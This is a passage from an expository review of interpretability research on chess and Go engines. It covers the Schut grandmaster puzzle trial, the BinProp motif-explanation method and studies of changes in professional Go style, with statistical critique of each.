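Dictionary features need a novelty test just as much. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for finding "unknown" concepts, but those concepts can be familiar ones. It is unclear whether anyone has applied a novelty or teachability filter to a sparse autoencoder trained on a chess network. Lin and colleagues tested other properties of Leela's features, such as whether players found them consistent and whether the features affected moves.

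Both filters would be fairly easy to adapt to dictionary features. Each feature has a direction, so researchers could calculate its novelty score directly, or compare how often it is active in engine games and in human games. To test teachability, they could train a weaker Leela network on the positions where the feature is most active. Lin and colleagues trained their dictionary only on human games, so training one on engine games as well would give researchers more novel features to find.

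## Trials with grandmasters and other human players

Schut and colleagues gave puzzles for 13 of the surviving concepts to four chess grandmasters, to see whether people could learn from the same kind of examples as the student networks had. All four players found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the puzzles. But nobody in the trial studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the players learned the concepts or something more general about how AlphaZero plays.

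### Puzzles before and after

The players were all current or former world champions, in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, a player looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. In the third, the player tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They gave no labels or verbal explanations, because a generated description could have been wrong. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

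| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The counts add up to 13 of 52 before the lesson (25%) and 24 of 51 after it (47%). For the fourth player, in the last row, the preprint by Schut and colleagues gives 44% after the lesson, which fits 7 of 16. The journal version has 7 of 15 but keeps the preprint's gain of 6 percentage points. This one-puzzle inconsistency does not affect the overall result.

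The puzzles before and after the lesson were different, so the second set may have been easier. But the puzzles were split at random. If the lesson had no effect and each player could solve the same puzzles in either phase, a random split would put 24 or more of the solved puzzles in the last phase only about 2% of the time, by a rough calculation from the counts above. So the players probably did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

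Schut and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing concepts. Scores rose on 8 of the 13, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because even the least variation that fits these figures (five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three concepts with no change and two losses of 1) gives a standard error of about 0.32. In this most favourable case, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so it remains statistically significant, but by much less than the published figure suggests.

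Scores for single concepts are very weak evidence of learning. Two fell, although studying a concept is unlikely to make a grandmaster worse at it. Schut and colleagues mention differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking as possible influences. With only four puzzles in each phase, either could easily change a score by one or two.

### One concept that a player learned and one that a player did not

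The journal version describes two puzzles for a concept on which one grandmaster's score rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. In the first, White has to decide where to develop a bishop on move 9. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which invites Black to attack the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, giving the same position as the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

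That pawn matters a few moves later, when White lets Black capture the queen in AlphaZero's line and gets only a knight and a bishop for it. By the usual count, White gives up 9 points of material for 6. White still stands better because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the researchers were surprised to see White combine them by provoking a small weakness so that a long-term queen sacrifice would work later.

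In the second puzzle, AlphaZero, playing White, moves its queen to d2. In one continuation, it later sacrifices its b-pawn by pushing it to b4, even though its king is on b1, directly behind the pawn. Players normally avoid opening lines in front of their king, but this push gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed the queen move at first but, after seeing AlphaZero's lines, explained that it stops a knight move, protects a pawn and prepares the push to b4.

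It isn't obvious what these two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic aims, often by improving piece placement, but they acknowledge that this description may be incomplete. It is also broad enough to cover much good chess, so it's hard to say what the grandmaster learned. The score is inconclusive too, because if the player could have solved two of the eight puzzles from the start, a random split would have put both in the last phase 21% of the time.

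This is the concept that the researchers' graph linked to space and recapturing. Both links fit the puzzles, since White wins back material after losing the queen in the first and gains space in the second. But neither link concerns the pawn on h6 or the exposed king, which decide whether the first plan works. The graph shows which familiar ideas are related to the concept, but not how AlphaZero combines them.

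The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes, with a graph, a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero puts space ahead of material. Players already know that space can be worth some material. The difficult part is judging how much and in which positions, and the grandmaster may have failed because four examples without an explanation were too few to learn that. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues suggest more generally that people have strong habits about which concepts apply in a position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material. But the puzzles in the last phase may also have been harder, so we can't conclude from the score that this concept is harder to learn than others.

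### What else could have raised the scores

The most serious alternative explanation for the improvement is that the grandmasters learned to look for AlphaZero's kind of move. The search for puzzles began with positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chooses a different move, so the natural move is probably wrong in many of the puzzles. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player could reasonably adopt the rule "reject the obvious move and look for a quiet one". This would raise the score on every concept even if the player understood none of them.

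In the journal version, Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may have primed the players to search for complex and counterintuitive moves, which the preprint's results can't rule out. They argue that such experienced players are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas anyway. This is reasonable, but the first-phase scores weaken it a little. The players found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson, so their usual search was missing most of them.

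The scoring makes the problem worse, because a player can match AlphaZero's move without having the same plan. Someone might play 9.Bg5 just to provoke the pawn, for example, without seeing the queen sacrifice. A player could also lose a point for a good move that AlphaZero ranks second. The researchers asked the grandmasters to describe their thinking at each stage, which could help separate lucky matches from real understanding. But they have not published each player's solutions, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check this.

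The student networks, which did have a control, provide some evidence of concept-specific learning, though some of what they learned was general too. The most important difference from grandmasters here is that a world champion, unlike these networks, can state a rule like "reject the obvious move" after a few examples and apply it deliberately.

The players' comments are better evidence that the ideas are unfamiliar. They called AlphaZero's moves "clever" and "something new", and one described an idea as "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. Their reactions test novelty more directly than a comparison of two collections of games, because they know what top players know. However, the comments quoted in the journal version are about individual moves and plans, so they don't show that the players recognised a common idea behind the puzzles for one concept.

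The players also saw only positions and lines of play, much as they would when studying with any chess engine, and never the concept vectors themselves. Researchers used the vectors to choose which positions to group together, and the trial doesn't show whether that grouping helped. To find out, they would need a comparison group that studied the same number of AlphaZero's difficult moves, chosen without regard to concept. Researchers could also test players on concepts they hadn't studied, as they could with the student networks. They already had the material for this because the players had different sets of concepts, but the extra testing would have taken more of the players' time.

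Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions. They published all the prototypes used in the trial, so other researchers could repeat it with more players. Less experienced players are easier to recruit, but they may need more than examples alone to learn from.

### Explanations that people can read

A verbal explanation would make it easier to check what a player has learned. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tries to provide one with BinProp, a method in which a language model writes short programs that recognise motifs on the board. BinProp uses only the engine's evaluations of positions, not its network's activations, as Zhou and colleagues did when they calculated stone interactions for KataGo. It can find ideas that explain why a move is good, but it can't show that the engine represents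 them.

The chess version starts with 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad, according to Stockfish. In each of 100 rounds, the language model proposes a motif $f$, a program that answers true or false for any position. BinProp measures how much more often the motif occurs in the winning set $W$ than in the losing set $L$:

$$\Delta(f) = \Pr[f=1\mid W] - \Pr[f=1\mid L]$$

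The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if this difference exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't mostly duplicate a stronger one.

To explain a move, BinProp compares positions that can follow it with positions that can follow a weaker move. It measures how often a motif is true in the first group and how often it is false in the second, and the lower figure is the motif's fit. It then ranks the motifs by $\Delta(f)$ times fit. For example, if the material motif is true in 75% of the good continuations and false in 50% of the bad ones, its fit is 0.50 and its ranking score is 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.28.

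The test uses 24 new positions in three groups of eight. One group follows the good move and another follows the weaker one. The third begins with the good move, but the player then makes a mistake and loses the advantage. The third group helps detect superficial explanations. For instance, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly but still be true after the mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, so one that is right in 7, 6 and 4 of the eight positions scores 0.50.

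These are the average scores for four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, first when asked directly for motifs and then with BinProp:

| Model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |

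Even the BinProp scores are low. A program that answered true or false at random for each position would average about 0.35, since the lowest of three random accuracies is usually below one half. Motifs can score lower because they often give the same answer on similar boards. For example, a motif that stays true after the mistake gets every position in the third group wrong and scores zero. The averages therefore combine some useful motifs with many that fail completely in at least one group.

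The scores have some connection with chess strength. The researchers built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs and compared their choices of continuation with Stockfish's. Sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

In the human study, 15 titled players compared pairs of explanations from the same language model, one produced directly and one with BinProp, without knowing which was which. They preferred the BinProp explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no overall preference. Two players who judged the same question chose the same explanation only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

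Preference for BinProp rose to 74.6% on questions where the players were unanimous, but leaving out the divided questions should raise the figure somewhat by itself. Suppose two players answer ten questions. Both choose BinProp on four, both choose the other explanation on two, and they disagree on four. BinProp gets 60% of all the choices but 67% of those on unanimous questions. The interval for the unanimous questions, from 48.4% to 94.7%, still includes 50%.

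The study also measured which explanation players liked, but not whether they played better after reading it. Schut and colleagues tested whether players improved without giving them an explanation.

Many of BinProp's motifs are familiar, as one would expect when a language model proposes them. Examples include having two bishops against one and having a dangerous passed pawn. One of the stranger ones counts material only in the central block of squares from c3 to f6 and requires a lead of two points there. In Go, the motifs include estimates of territory from nearby stones and comparisons of how many stones each side has in groups close to capture. The motifs are useful for describing a position, but the paper doesn't test whether any are new to experts.

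For comparison, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* includes a method that does use activations. It detects 21 labelled concepts inside Leela and asks a language model to write commentary based on the five most relevant. With Fable 5, this method scored 0.051, compared with 0.296 for BinProp. The result shows that a link to the network's internals doesn't automatically produce a better explanation. However, it isn't good evidence against using activations, because the method can mention only a few predefined concepts and its commentary had to be translated into programs before scoring.

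### What Go players learned from the moves alone

Players were learning from these programs before anyone extracted concepts from their networks. Chess masters who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often advances its h-pawn to h6 to restrict a castled king's movement. They could describe the idea and use it without knowing anything about the network.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine discoveries, includes more examples from Go. In one account, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes how AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered human joseki, the standard corner sequences, during its 40 days of training. It then abandoned some of them for its own. According to Silver, professionals studied the new sequences, which became the norm in top competitions. He says that players also now accept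 AlphaGo's move 37 as reasonable. The move was a shoulder hit, a diagonal move against an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge, and players had learned to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth.

This is one developer's account. A player can also memorise a corner sequence without understanding it well enough to respond when the opponent deviates. Changes in how people play later in the game are more informative because the positions vary too much to memorise.

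*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* looks for such changes in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It treats the groups of stones and the disputed areas on a board as a network. To find out how strongly two of them are linked, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point and use KataGo to see how the predicted ownership of each changes. They repeat this many times and calculate the link as

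$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two, $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the changes in ownership, and the bar means an average over the added stones. The length $L_0$ shrinks as the board fills up. The factors $E_i$ and $E_j$ depend on things like a group's liberties and the size of a disputed area.

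The researchers call their measure of complexity strategic tension. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, and it is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. For example, with three groups, the tension is 0.1 if only two are linked with a strength of 0.1, but 0.2 if all three are linked to each other at that strength, because a change in one can then affect both of the others.

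Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals since 2016 consistently average higher tension than those in 2000–2015, and their average is close to the level in Leela Zero's games. Modern players seem to leave more of the board unsettled at once, as the programs do.

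A general improvement in playing strength is unlikely to explain the rise in tension. When the researchers compared players of different ranks, tension fell as skill increased, because beginners get into many messy local fights. Professionals also didn't simply copy where engines play. Since 2016, they have played slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, whereas the mixed group of engines in the study plays farther away and makes less contact.

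However, the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory. The researchers note that it coincided with earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, which used tree search but were far weaker than AlphaGo. Professionals may have learned from these programs, or their style may already have been changing for other reasons. The figures come from only about 150 games per four-year period, and the study has no comparable group of professionals who avoided engines. The study can therefore show that human play became more like machine play after 2016, but it can't show how much of the change the machines caused.

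The human error rate still rises through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, so higher tension isn't the same as better play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* cites earlier research linking exposure to AI in board games with better and more novel moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns. Dharna and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shin and colleagues as part of their evidence that ideas from programs have changed how experts approach games.

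These Go players could use engines every day for years, trying their own moves and seeing how the program replied. The four grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and saw only the lines that the researchers gave them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that they can find out why it doesn't choose the move they would have chosen.
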